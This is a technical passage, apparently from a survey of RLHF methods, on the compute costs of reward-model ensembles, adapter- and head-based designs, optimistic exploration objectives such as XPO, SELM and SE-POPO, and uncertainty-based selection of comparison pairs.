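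Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, and training it takes about six. With four models of equal size, one PPO step therefore takes about 20 operations per weight and token: 2 for generation, 6 for scoring by the reward, reference and value models, and 12 for training the policy and value models. Generation accounts for only a tenth of these operations but takes about two-thirds of the time.

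Two more reward models add 4 operations. If generation takes 65% of the time and the rest grows in proportion to the number of operations, each step takes about 8% longer. How the work is arranged across GPUs can affect step time more. For PPO with separate policy and value models, Besta and colleagues reduced the time per step by a median factor of 1.49 relative to verl, a widely used training system, mostly by better planning which GPU does what and when.

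An ensemble might be able to score responses using GPU capacity that would otherwise sit idle. *OPPO* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports GPU utilisation below 40% during generation. Its system lets the reward model start processing a response while the policy is still generating it. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, the system reached the same reward in 2,300 minutes instead of 4,300, though part of the gain came from postponing unusually long responses. The experiments used a single reward model and did not test whether the idle capacity would be enough for several.

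### Costs that recur with every round

Some costs arise only once. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026), for example, pretraining the value model took about 0.5 GPU-hours for maths and 50 for tasks in a computer terminal, and all PPO runs in each setting shared the result. An ensemble that guides data collection has three costs that recur:

- Each new batch of comparisons has to train every member.
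- Every member has to score every candidate. With 16 candidates per prompt and three members, that makes 48 passes.
- Choosing the most informative pair from 16 candidates requires eight times as much generation as simply comparing two responses. The software can process the prompt once and share the result, but it has to generate every response separately.

The price of human labels depends on how long people need to compare two responses, not on the size or number of the networks.

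### When do saved labels pay for the computation?

Suppose a plain method needs $N_0$ labels to reach a certain quality and an ensemble method needs only $N_1$. The ensemble saves money if

$$(N_0-N_1)\,p_{\text{label}}>(H_{\text{train}}+H_{\text{score}}+H_{\text{gen}})\,p_{\text{GPU}},$$

where $p_{\text{label}}$ is the price of a label, $p_{\text{GPU}}$ is the price of a GPU-hour, and the three $H$ terms are the additional GPU-hours for training, scoring and generation.

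Suppose the plain method needs 10,000 labels and the ensemble method needs 8,000. For each label, the plain method generates two responses of 500 tokens, and the ensemble method generates 16 of the same length. The plain method trains one reward model and the ensemble method trains three, each with 9 billion parameters. Both methods retrain their reward models in each of ten rounds, with one pass over all the labels collected so far.

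The assumed generation speed of 1,500 tokens per second is close to the 1,583 tokens per second per H100 GPU that *To Critic Or Not To Critic* reports for terminal tasks, a figure that includes time spent waiting for tools. The other two speeds are assumptions based on the operation counts above.

| Cost | Additional tokens | Tokens per second | Additional GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 54 million | 1,500 | 10.0 |
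| Scoring | 192 million | 20,000 | 2.7 |
| Training | 77 million | 6,700 | 3.2 |

The total is about 16 GPU-hours, or 48 dollars at an assumed price of 3 dollars per hour. Since the ensemble saves 2,000 labels, it breaks even at 2.4 cents per label. If a human comparison costs 1 dollar, the ensemble saves 2,000 dollars in labeling for 48 dollars of computing. Even if computing cost ten times as much, the labeling savings would be about four times the computing cost.

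A RUNE-style bonus would require more compute, because every member also has to score the responses generated during policy training. For a million responses, two additional members would need another 14 GPU-hours, which would raise the break-even price to about 4.5 cents.

The result reverses when another model provides the labels, because 2,000 labels at a tenth of a cent each cost only 2 dollars, less than the additional computing. In many experiments, including COPO's, a reward model replaces the human judge, so the labels saved matter only because they represent human labels.

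The example also leaves out the cost of development. The language-model experiments in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* used about 21,000 GPU-hours, including tuning and diagnostics. At 3 dollars per GPU-hour, that would cost about 63,000 dollars, so extensive tuning can cancel out what a method saves on labels. The 20% saving in labels is also an assumption that only experiments can justify.

### Adapters, heads and frozen features

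Most attempts to make ensembles smaller let the members share a network. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, proposed giving each member its own low-rank adapters (LoRA), because keeping even five large language models in memory is often impossible. An adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix, whose own weights stay fixed. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 adapter has 65,536 weights, 0.4% of the original 16.8 million.

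Another option is to give one shared network several heads, small final layers that each turn the same hidden state into a score. Heads are so small that Asghari and colleagues use 100 of them in a method described later. If developers also freeze the shared network, they can compute and store its hidden states once, then train only the heads.

The table below shows the memory needed to train three 9-billion-parameter reward models at once, calculated as before and with adapters that add 0.5% more parameters per member.

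| Design | Memory | What differs between members |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 324 GB | All weights |
| Heads on a shared, trained network | 108 GB | The heads |
| Adapters on a frozen network | 20 GB | The adapters and heads |
| Heads on a frozen network | 18 GB | The heads |

Adapters save more memory than computation. They change the hidden states inside the network, so each ensemble member needs its own pass through all the layers, whereas an ensemble of heads needs only a single pass. *Soft Specialists* (2026) points out that the software can run the adapter members in parallel, or in smaller groups when memory is short.

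*LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) compared an ensemble of 16 adapters with 16 separate models on image classification. The adapters needed about a ninth of the memory for inference and ran more than five times as fast, but training took about as long.

Sharing weights can also reduce the memory needed for the rest of the pipeline. For models with 7 and 29 billion parameters, *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) describes keeping one base model in GPU memory and representing the other three PPO models as adapters and heads. However, when the policy and value model share weights that are still being trained, updating one also changes the other. Besta and colleagues therefore treat this kind of sharing as a change to the trained model, not just a faster way to run it.

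### What a shared network hides

An ensemble is useful for exploration only if its members disagree where they might be wrong. Suppose the score from head $k$ is $\theta_k^\top z$, where $z$ is the hidden state from the shared network. The ensemble's uncertainty about which of two responses is better is then

$$\operatorname{std}_k\big(\theta_k^\top(z_1-z_2)\big).$$

Suppose two summaries differ only in a date, which is wrong in one of them. If the shared network gives both the same hidden state, $z_1-z_2$ is zero and each head scores the two summaries equally, so the disagreement is zero however many heads there are. This looks like certainty that the summaries are equally good, and a disagreement bonus won't reward the policy for exploring the difference. Training the heads on comparisons of such summaries wouldn't help either, because no choice of $\theta_k$ can give the two different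 scores.

Adapters are less restricted because they can change how the network represents the data, but they may still turn out too similar. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) reports that ordinary adapter ensembles estimated uncertainty poorly, probably for this reason, and adds a training term that makes the adapters differ more. Separate models are the least restricted, but they often start from the same pretrained model and learn from the same comparisons, so they can share errors too. Shared errors are also a problem for ensembles meant to make a policy cautious, a use discussed later.

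With frozen features, performance depends heavily on what the network learned beforehand. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) found that adapters alone worked badly on a network that had never learned to predict rewards.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compared adapters and three other ways to estimate uncertainty:

- **Small-network heads** read the hidden states of a frozen language model.
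- **A Bayesian linear head** reads the same hidden states and computes $u=\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z}$. This is the square root of the elliptical bonus from the previous section, except that $H$ collects the differences between the hidden states of compared responses.
- **Dropout** randomly switches off some of the inputs to a DPO-trained model's last layer, and the method measures how much the implicit reward varies.

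No method was best in every setting. When the researchers started from general Qwen 3 models, both kinds of head did worse than adapters and dropout. The heads did much better on top of Skywork reward models, which had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. Using frozen features therefore takes little compute partly because a large reward-training run has already been done. The tests measured accuracy and calibration on existing comparisons, so they don't show which method would explore best. Because compute was limited, the researchers tested adapters and dropout only on models with at most 4 billion parameters.

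In *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, Li, Oh and Li (2025) call explicit uncertainty estimates generally "computationally prohibitive" for large language models, and prefer bonuses that need no additional network. That is fair for an ensemble of complete models when memory is limited, but not for heads on a frozen network. The main weakness of heads is that they can't use information the shared network fails to represent.

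### Removing the value or reward model

Developers can also free memory by removing the value model, one of the four standard models, as GRPO does. This saves 108 GB in the example above and loses little information about uncertain preferences, because the value model only predicts the reward model's score. But GRPO needs several responses per prompt, which also take memory. *OR Else* (2026) had room for only two responses per prompt in its small-scale experiments, and estimates that eight would have needed 18 to 20 GB, more than was available. The spread of scores within such a group can't replace an ensemble, because it measures how much the responses differ rather than how reliable their scores are.

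Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, uses one model as both the reward model and the value function. Two terms added to the usual Bradley–Terry loss train the model's output at every token to predict the final score. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy at picking the better of two responses from only their first halves rose from 51% to 85%. Merging the two models reduced peak GPU memory in PPO by 27% and time per step by 19%, without lowering the quality of the policy.

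Removing the reward model is a bigger problem for exploration, because RUNE-style methods compare several reward estimates. *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (2025) replaces the reward model and the trained value model with a single frozen value model. On eight A100 GPUs, this reduced memory from 41.4 to 27.5 GB per GPU and halved the time per batch. DPO needs only the policy and the reference model, which take 126 GB in the example. A single policy gives only one estimate of DPO's implicit reward, so measuring uncertainty requires something like dropout or several policies.

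A frozen model also can't learn from what the policy discovers. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a value model on about 560,000 program-checked answers to maths problems, then froze it and used it as the only reward. In one setting, this took 19% fewer GPU-hours than PPO with a checker and gave better results. But the frozen model scored longer answers lower even when they were equally correct, and a policy trained on its raw scores stopped reasoning. Correcting the scores for length and converting them to pass or fail solved this problem. The researchers could diagnose it because they had a program to check the answers.

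## Can exploration be built into the training objective instead?

A language model assigns a probability to every response it could write, and DPO treats these probabilities as an implicit measure of reward. Several methods use this to explore without an ensemble or a novelty network. They choose, from the policies that fit the comparisons about equally well, one that implies much more reward is still attainable. This doesn't require measuring how uncertain the reward of a particular response is.

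The simplest to state is Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), by Xie and colleagues, which changes one line of online DPO.

### From probabilities to optimism

The derivation of DPO wrote the reward in terms of the best policy under a KL penalty. Rearranged, that equation is

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=r(x,y)-V(x),\qquad V(x)=\beta\log Z(x).$$

Here $V(x)$ is the highest value of the KL-regularised objective that any policy can reach on the prompt $x$. In the same way, any policy π is the best policy for its own implicit reward:

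$$\hat r_\pi(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

If the policy makes a response ten times as likely as the reference model does, the response has an implicit reward of about 2.3β.

Now average the first equation over responses from the reference model, for a policy π that is optimal for the reward $r$:

$$V(x)-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r(x,y)]=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

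The left-hand side is how much the best policy gains over the reference model's average response, after subtracting the KL penalty. On the right-hand side, training changes only π, so a policy implies a larger gain if it gives less probability to the responses the reference model generates. An optimistic algorithm can favor such policies as long as they still fit the comparisons.

Each round $t$ of XPO has three steps:

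1. The current policy writes a response $y^{(t)}$ to a prompt $x^{(t)}$, and the reference model writes another, $\tilde y^{(t)}$.
2. A person or a model picks the better one, and the pair joins the comparisons collected so far.
3. The next policy is

$$\pi^{(t+1)}=\arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\left\{\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\pi\big(\tilde y^{(i)}\mid x^{(i)}\big)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)\right\}.$$

Π is the set of policies under consideration, and α sets the strength of the optimism. With α = 0, the objective matches online DPO, except that online DPO draws both responses from the current policy. The bonus uses only the reference model's responses, whether or not they were preferred. The DPO loss already uses the log-probabilities of both responses in every pair, so the bonus needs no additional network or pass through the policy.

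### One update by hand

Suppose the prompt asks why the sea has tides, and β = 1. The reference model answers with a paragraph 49.5% of the time, a list 49.5% of the time and an analogy 1% of the time. The data so far consists of 100 pairs, each comparing a paragraph with a list. The reference model wrote the paragraph in half of them and the list in the other half. People preferred the paragraph in 73 of the 100 pairs.

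The next table compares two policies that fit these comparisons equally well, with α = 0.01.

| | Paragraph | List | Analogy | DPO loss | Optimism term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 0.723 | 0.267 | 0.01 | 58.3 | −0.82 |
| Second policy | 0.365 | 0.135 | 0.50 | 58.3 | −1.51 |

DPO does not favor either policy. XPO selects the second because its total is lower by 0.68. In the next round, this policy writes the analogy half the time, while the reference model almost always writes a paragraph or a list, so someone will soon compare the analogy with one of the others.

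If the analogy loses to a paragraph, this single comparison adds about 4.2 to the second policy's DPO loss but only 0.5 to the first's. The difference is much greater than the 0.68 that the second policy gained from optimism, so XPO stops favoring the analogy. If the analogy wins, the second policy's DPO loss barely changes and the first policy's rises by 0.9.

The optimism term would fall further if the analogy's probability rose above 50%. Without a limit, the update would put nearly all the probability on the one response that nobody has compared. The table's 50% is the limit if no policy in Π can make a response more than 50 times as likely as the reference model does. XPO's theory includes a limit of this kind.

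### What XPO guarantees

Xie and colleagues assume that people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$. They also make two assumptions about the policies:

- **Realizability.** Π contains the best policy for the KL-regularised objective.
- **Bounded ratios.** Every policy in Π satisfies $|\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))|\le V_{\max}/\beta$ for every response.

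Their measure of coverage is the coverability described earlier, which in symbols is

$$C_{\text{cov}}(\Pi)=\inf_{\mu}\,\sup_{\pi\in\Pi}\,C(\pi,\mu).$$

With a suitable α, the best policy $\hat\pi$ from $T$ rounds then satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to a constant factor,

$$J_\beta(\pi^*)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;(V_{\max}+R_{\max})\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}(\Pi)\,\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)\,\log^2T}{T}}.$$

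Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the error takes four times as many comparisons, and doubling the coverability doubles the number. The bound doesn't depend on how well the reference model covers good responses.

Online DPO has no such guarantee. Xie and colleagues construct a problem with two responses in which the reference model rarely writes the better one. On this problem, with constant probability, online DPO stays at least 1/8 below the best achievable value for the first $\tfrac12e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds, which is about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01 but about 260 at β = 0.02. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) gives the best values of β for OpenAI's InstructGPT as around 0.01 and 0.02. How much this result matters in practice therefore depends heavily on β and on the scale of the rewards.

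XPO's theorem bounds the number of comparisons needed, but not the computing time. It also assumes that training finds the exact minimum in step 3, which is a strong assumption because the optimism term makes the objective non-convex.

In the tides example, suppose the analogy now makes up 1% of the reference responses in the bonus. With the ratio of paragraphs to lists fixed, the optimism term is highest when the policy also writes the analogy 1% of the time, and it falls as the analogy becomes rarer or more common. The exact minimum is on the side where the analogy is more common. But gradient descent lowers the term from wherever the policy starts, and ordinary DPO can first push the analogy's share below 1%. If training raises the paragraph's score by 0.5 and lowers the list's by 0.5, the share falls to about 0.9%. The bonus then makes the analogy even rarer.

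The optimisation problem is convex when β is large, but Xie and colleagues expect it to get harder as β approaches zero, which is where XPO has its greatest advantage over online DPO. The theorem's choice of α also depends on the coverability, which is unknown for real language models, so developers have to tune α.

The guarantee also requires deterministic transitions, so it doesn't cover a conversation in which a user's replies are random.

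### SELM and VPO

Two other groups proposed similar bonuses in the same week. *Self-Exploring Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a reward model instead of a policy. Its method, SELM, looks for a reward function that fits the comparisons and also allows some policy to score much better than the reference model. Replacing the reward with the implicit reward turns this into the DPO loss plus αβ times the average log-probability of the reference model's responses, which is essentially XPO's objective.

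The gradient shows what this bonus favours. For each response that the policy writes, the bonus lowers the response's log-probability with a weight of

$$e^{-\hat r_\pi(x,y)/\beta}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}.$$

Under the first policy in the table, the weights are 1.85 for the list, 1 for the analogy and 0.68 for the paragraph, so the bonus acts most strongly against the list, which people have already rejected. Zhang and colleagues consider this an improvement on DPO, which tends to move probability from the reference model's responses to unseen text of any quality. SELM also differs in this respect from COPO, whose count bonus rewards a rare response even if its predicted reward is low.

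In practice, SELM replaces the reference model with the latest policy after every round, so its bonus steers training away from responses the previous policy generated. XPO always compares with the original reference model.

VPO, the method in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024), fits a reward model with a bias towards the responses that lead to the highest value. When all the data are offline, it reverses the sign of this bias, which makes it pessimistic. Li and Yan describe the online version's bonus as the best achievable value minus the average reward of a fixed calibration policy. VPO draws both responses in each pair from the current policy.

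### When preferences are one-sided

XPO's error bound contains the factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$, so the number of comparisons needed for a fixed error grows with the square of this factor, $e^{4R_{\max}}$. Raising $R_{\max}$ from 1 to 3 multiplies the required number by about 3,000 through this factor alone. The bound for SELM's theoretical version also grows exponentially with the permitted range of implicit rewards.

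Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that this reflects a weakness in the algorithms and not only in the proofs. Large reward ranges arise when one response is almost always better than another, as with a correct and an incorrect answer to a question with a single solution.

Suppose we want to know which of two good answers is better, and their true rewards differ by 1. If people compare the answers directly, the better one wins 73% of the time. About 15 comparisons are enough to put the expected difference from 50% at two standard errors. But XPO compares new responses with those of the reference model. If the reference answer has reward 0, the same standard requires these numbers:

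| Rewards of the two good answers | Their win rates against the reference answer | Comparisons needed for each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 95.3% and 88.1% | About 120 |
| 6 and 5 | 99.75% and 99.33% | About 2,000 |
| 10 and 9 | 99.995% and 99.988% | About 111,000 |

Both good answers almost always win, so nearly every comparison gives the same result. Human error makes this worse. If people answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assume, the figure in the last row rises to about 77 million.

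SE-POPO, Chen and colleagues' method, makes two changes. First, it draws the second response in each pair from a sampler that it periodically replaces with its latest trained policy. As the sampler improves, good responses are compared with other good responses, and the comparisons become informative again.

SE-POPO also replaces the reward bonus with the predicted probability that the policy's response beats the sampler's:

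$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_{\text{sam}}}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\pi(x,y)-\hat r_\pi(x,y')\big)\Big].$$

This bonus levels off as the probability approaches 1, so raising the estimated reward of a response that already looks certain to win adds almost nothing to the bonus.

A lemma connects the two changes. If a response's reward is at most 1 higher than that of the sampler's response, it falls short of the best reward by at most $20R_{\max}$ times the response's shortfall in win probability. This factor grows linearly with the reward range instead of exponentially. Chen and colleagues use the lemma to prove that the number of comparisons grows only polynomially with $R_{\max}$, which settles a question Xie and colleagues left open.

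### Which two responses to compare

Li and Yan trace the problem to a mismatch between what the bonus encourages and what the comparisons measure. They show this mismatch in two examples, each with three possible responses.

In the first case, one response has reward 1 and the other two have reward 0. VPO's optimism bonus is measured relative to a calibration policy that mostly produces the good response. If the first pair contains only the two bad responses, neither has been compared with the good one, so their rewards relative to it are uncertain and the bonus favours them. VPO samples both responses in each pair from the current policy, so it keeps comparing the bad responses with each other and learns nothing about the good one.

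With probability at least 16%, VPO stays at least 0.5 below the best value for about $\tfrac12e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$ rounds, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward the algorithm allows. If $r_{\max}$ is ten times β, that is about 11,000 rounds.

Drawing one response from the reference model, as XPO does, fixes this example but fails in the second, where the reference model nearly always writes a response with reward 0 and two rare responses have rewards $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}-2$. Both rare responses beat the common one almost every time, so the comparisons hardly ever show which of the two is better.

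This second result is weaker than the first because it guarantees a shortfall of only 0.01, with probability at least 1/64. It shows that this sampling scheme can take exponentially long, but not that large or frequent failures are likely.

The solution that Li and Yan propose is to compare the current policy with the previous one and to measure optimism against the current policy. The methods then differ as follows:

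| Method | Responses compared | What the bonus increases |
|---|---|---|
| XPO | Current policy and reference model | Predicted gain over the reference model |
| SELM, as tested | One new response and two stored ones, of which the best and worst form the pair | Predicted gain over the previous round's policy |
| VPO | Two from the current policy | Predicted gain over a fixed calibration policy |
| SE-POPO | Current policy and a sampler updated at intervals | Predicted win rate against the sampler |
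| Li and Yan | Current and previous policy | Predicted gain over the current policy |

Their total shortfall over $T$ rounds grows as $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, which is close to $\sqrt T$ for small β, and depends polynomially on the reward range. But the analysis has no prompts and treats every response as a separate option. The bound includes the square of the number of responses, so it gives no useful guarantee for text, given the $10^{541}$ possible 100-token responses from an earlier section. XPO's bound can be much smaller because coverability depends on which policies the model can represent.

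### Do these bonuses produce optimism at all?

Li and colleagues, who proposed the General Exploratory Bonus (GEB), make a more basic objection. They treat the earlier bonus as the best achievable value, $V(x)$, averaged over prompts, and prove that, under a KL penalty, training with this bonus produces the same set of policies as training without it.

We can see why by adding a constant $c$ to the reward of every response to one prompt. This raises $V(x)$ by $c$, so the bonus pays for a shift that, as before, has no effect on behaviour. If we remove the shift by using the implicit reward, then

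$$V(x)=\beta\log\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r_\pi(x,y)/\beta}=\beta\log\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)=\beta\log 1=0$$

for every policy. In the tides example, this bonus is zero for both policies, so it gives no reason to try the analogy.

The argument is correct for that bonus, but XPO's optimism term corresponds to $V(x)$ minus the reference model's average reward. The constant $c$ raises both quantities equally, so it cancels. The difference is 0.12 for the first policy and 0.75 for the second, so this term favours trying the analogy. The published SELM objective contains the same subtraction, and VPO, as Li and Yan state it, subtracts the calibration policy's average reward instead. The lemma omits the subtraction, so it doesn't show that the three methods fail.

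XPO's term even passes the test for optimism that Li and colleagues propose. They require the incentive to make a response more likely to be weaker for responses that past policies sampled more often, and in their analysis they use the reference model's probability to represent past sampling. The derivative of XPO's bonus with respect to $\pi(y\mid x)$ is proportional to

$$-\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)},$$

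which falls as $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ rises, as the test requires.

Their objection is stronger for other penalties. Li and colleagues show that with the forward KL, which swaps the two distributions in the KL divergence, the bonus becomes the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the reference model's responses. This is XPO's term with the opposite sign. The bonus equals −0.12 for the first policy and −0.75 for the second, and it reaches its maximum of zero when the policy matches the reference model. A developer who changed the penalty but kept the same recipe would therefore discourage exploration.

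GEB avoids this by adding a correction to the reward that depends on the reference model. Subtracting the reference model's average reward would also remove the pull towards that model. The best achievable value is at least this average, because the reference model achieves it with no penalty. The difference between the two therefore reaches its minimum, zero, when the policy equals the reference model.

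Even so, moving away from the reference model isn't the same as seeking uncertainty. People may have compared a response many times even though the reference model rarely generates it. In XPO, only the DPO loss depends on those comparisons.

### Faster learning under other penalties

The forward and ordinary KL are both f-divergences, penalties of the form $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[f(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})]$ for a convex function $f$. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) analyses online learning for a broad class of these divergences and obtains much better rates than XPO's.

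Their first algorithm returns to an explicit estimate of uncertainty. Let $\mathcal R$ be the set of possible reward functions. For two of them, let Δ be the difference between the reward gaps that they predict for a pair of responses. The uncertainty about a new pair is

$$U(x,y_1,y_2)=\sup_{r,r'\in\mathcal R}\frac{\Delta(x,y_1,y_2)}{\sqrt{\xi+\sum_{i}\Delta(x_i,y_{1,i},y_{2,i})^2}},$$

where the sum runs over past comparisons and ξ is a small constant. The value is large if two reward functions agree on the past comparisons but disagree on the new pair. This resembles an ensemble that contains every possible reward model. If rewards are linear in fixed features, the bound on $U$ is the square root of an elliptical bonus for the difference between the two responses' features.

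The algorithm adds a bonus based on $U$ to the reward and compares responses from the current and previous policies. Its total shortfall over $T$ rounds grows as $\log T$ instead of $\sqrt T$. At 10,000 rounds, $\sqrt T$ is 100 and $\log T$ is about 9, though the actual shortfall also depends on constant factors.

The improvement comes from the penalty, which makes the best policy change smoothly with the reward. If the learned reward $\hat r$ never underestimates the true reward $r$, the KL version of the bound is

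$$J_\beta(\pi^*)-J_\beta(\pi_{\hat r})\le\frac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi_{\hat r}}\big[(\hat r(x,y)-r(x,y))^2\big].$$

Here $\pi_{\hat r}$ is the best policy for the learned reward. The error is squared, so making it ten times smaller makes the bound a hundred times smaller. The formula also shows why optimism helps. If the learned reward is never below the true reward, only errors on responses the policy generates matter, and those responses can soon be compared.

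The factor 1/β limits how useful the bound is. With β = 0.01, a typical reward error of 0.1 gives a bound of 1, which is useless because Wu and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1. An error of 0.01 tightens the bound to 0.01. Because of the same assumption, their result doesn't address the exponential penalty for large reward ranges.

Computing $U$ requires solving a difficult optimisation problem in every round, which XPO and SELM were designed to avoid. Wu and colleagues therefore propose a second algorithm, which chooses responses according to how sensitive the best policy is to small changes in reward. It needs no explicit uncertainty estimate, and its final policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/T. A later section considers another alternative, greedy sampling, which uses no bonus.

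### How large are the gains on language models?

SELM has the most detailed results. Zhang and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback for three rounds, as in the COPO experiments. The judge was PairRM, a ranking model with 0.4 billion parameters. The baseline was iterative DPO, with the same steps but no bonus. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Model and round | Iterative DPO | SELM |
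|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, round 1 | 20.5% | 20.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, round 2 | 22.1% | 21.8% |
| Zephyr-7B, round 3 | 22.2% | 24.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, round 1 | 30.9% | 31.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, round 2 | 33.9% | 33.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, round 3 | 33.2% | 34.7% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise gains of 16.2 and 11.8 percentage points over the starting models, but most of these come from iterative DPO. In the third round, the bonus adds 2.1 points for Zephyr and 1.5 for Llama. For Llama, SELM beats DPO's best round by only 0.8 points. SELM was no better than DPO in the second round, so its advantage comes only from the last round.

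On MT-Bench, SELM scored 7.61 with Zephyr and 8.25 with Llama, against 7.46 and 8.18 for the DPO baseline. These are averages of three runs without standard deviations, so we can't tell how much of the difference is chance. The comparison was at least fair, because Zhang and colleagues tuned the training settings for DPO and reused them for SELM, choosing only α separately. In direct comparisons on Zephyr, SELM also beat DPO trained on twice as much data.

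The evidence that SELM explores is less direct. Its responses had higher implicit rewards than DPO's, and a larger α led to higher PairRM scores. Both results fit the intended mechanism, but neither shows that the new comparisons covered more kinds of response or made the learned reward more accurate.

In their 2024 preprint, Xie and colleagues report a proof-of-concept experiment in which XPO matched several DPO variants with significantly less preference data. The conference version a year later contains only the theory. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* reports improvements, both online and offline, on summarisation and on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.

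In the first of the two later papers, Chen and colleagues found that SE-POPO beat baselines with and without exploration on every benchmark they tried. In the second, Li and colleagues tested three versions of GEB on several language models and under several divergences. The versions generally outperformed iterative DPO with the same penalty, and the best one also beat several earlier exploration bonuses. They also found that GEB led the policy to write more responses that were unlikely under the reference model. This is closer to a test of exploration than a win rate is, although the quality of an unlikely response may already be clear.

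## Do comparisons chosen by reward uncertainty save labels?

A developer can also leave the training objective unchanged, let the policy write several responses to each prompt, and ask for a judgement only on the pair the reward model is least certain about. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model trained with a method of this kind, developed at Google DeepMind, matched an offline pipeline that used 200,000 comparisons, with fewer than 20,000 of its own.

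But that tenfold saving comes from several changes at once, and two other groups found that random pairs did about as well as pairs chosen by a rule.

### The algorithm

The reward model is an epistemic neural network, which takes an index as an extra input. Its predictions vary with the index, and their spread indicates its uncertainty. The reward model's backbone starts as a copy of the policy, a Gemma model with about 9 billion parameters, and small heads take the backbone's last-layer embedding as input.

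Index 0 selects an ordinary head, which gives the best estimate of the reward. Each index from 1 to 100 selects an ensemble member, which adds the outputs of two small networks. The prior network keeps its random starting weights, while the other network learns from the comparisons.

The fixed networks keep the members from becoming too alike. Suppose the fixed networks of two members score a response at +1 and −1. If the data contain many comparisons of similar responses, each trainable network learns to correct its fixed network's score, and the two members end up with similar scores. Without such comparisons, neither trainable network has learned the correction, so the members still disagree. RUNE's ensemble has no fixed networks.

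Each round uses 64 prompts and has four steps:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, drawing every token from its five most probable.
2. The 100 members predict the preference for each of the 120 possible pairs. The algorithm sends the judge the pair on which these predictions vary most.
3. The 64 new comparisons update the backbone and the ordinary head. They then update the 100 trainable networks while the backbone stays frozen.
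4. The policy learns from the compared pair and from the pair with the highest and lowest predicted rewards. It also writes 16 responses to each of another 64 prompts, which nobody labels, and learns from the two best and two worst.

Counting each pair in both orders, a round gives the policy 512 pairs to learn from but uses only 64 labels.

For a response $y$ paired with $y'$, the policy update multiplies the gradient of $\log\pi(y\mid x)$ by

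$$\hat p(y\succ y'\mid x)-\tfrac12+\epsilon,$$

where $\hat p$ is the preference that the ordinary head predicts. If $\hat p$ is 0.73 and ε is zero, the better response gets a weight of 0.23 and the worse one −0.23. With ε = 0.01, a value chosen here for illustration, the weights become 0.24 and −0.22.

Asghari and colleagues call ε an affirmative nudge. Without it, their online runs improved for a while and then collapsed. Lowering the learning rate delayed the collapse and using an earlier checkpoint avoided it, but both gave worse results than the nudge. Asghari and colleagues don't explain why such a small change works.

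The update also includes a KL penalty, but it pulls the policy towards a moving average of its own past weights instead of a fixed reference model. This limits how fast the policy changes more than how much it can eventually change.

### Choosing between three candidates

One of the published prompts asks whether a remark about drinking water expresses positive or negative sentiment. Suppose the policy has written three answers and the ensemble has three members instead of 100, which give these hypothetical rewards:

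| Answer | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Positive." | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| "Positive sentiment." | 1.8 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| "Neutral." | 0.0 | 0.9 | 2.0 |

The Bradley–Terry model turns the differences into predicted preferences for the first answer in each pair:

| Pair | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |
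| "Positive." and "Neutral." | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.097 |
| "Positive sentiment." and "Neutral." | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.096 |

The algorithm sends "Positive." and "Neutral." to the judge. The members also disagree about the reward for "Positive sentiment.", but their scores for the two positive answers rise and fall together, so the disagreement cancels in the difference between them.

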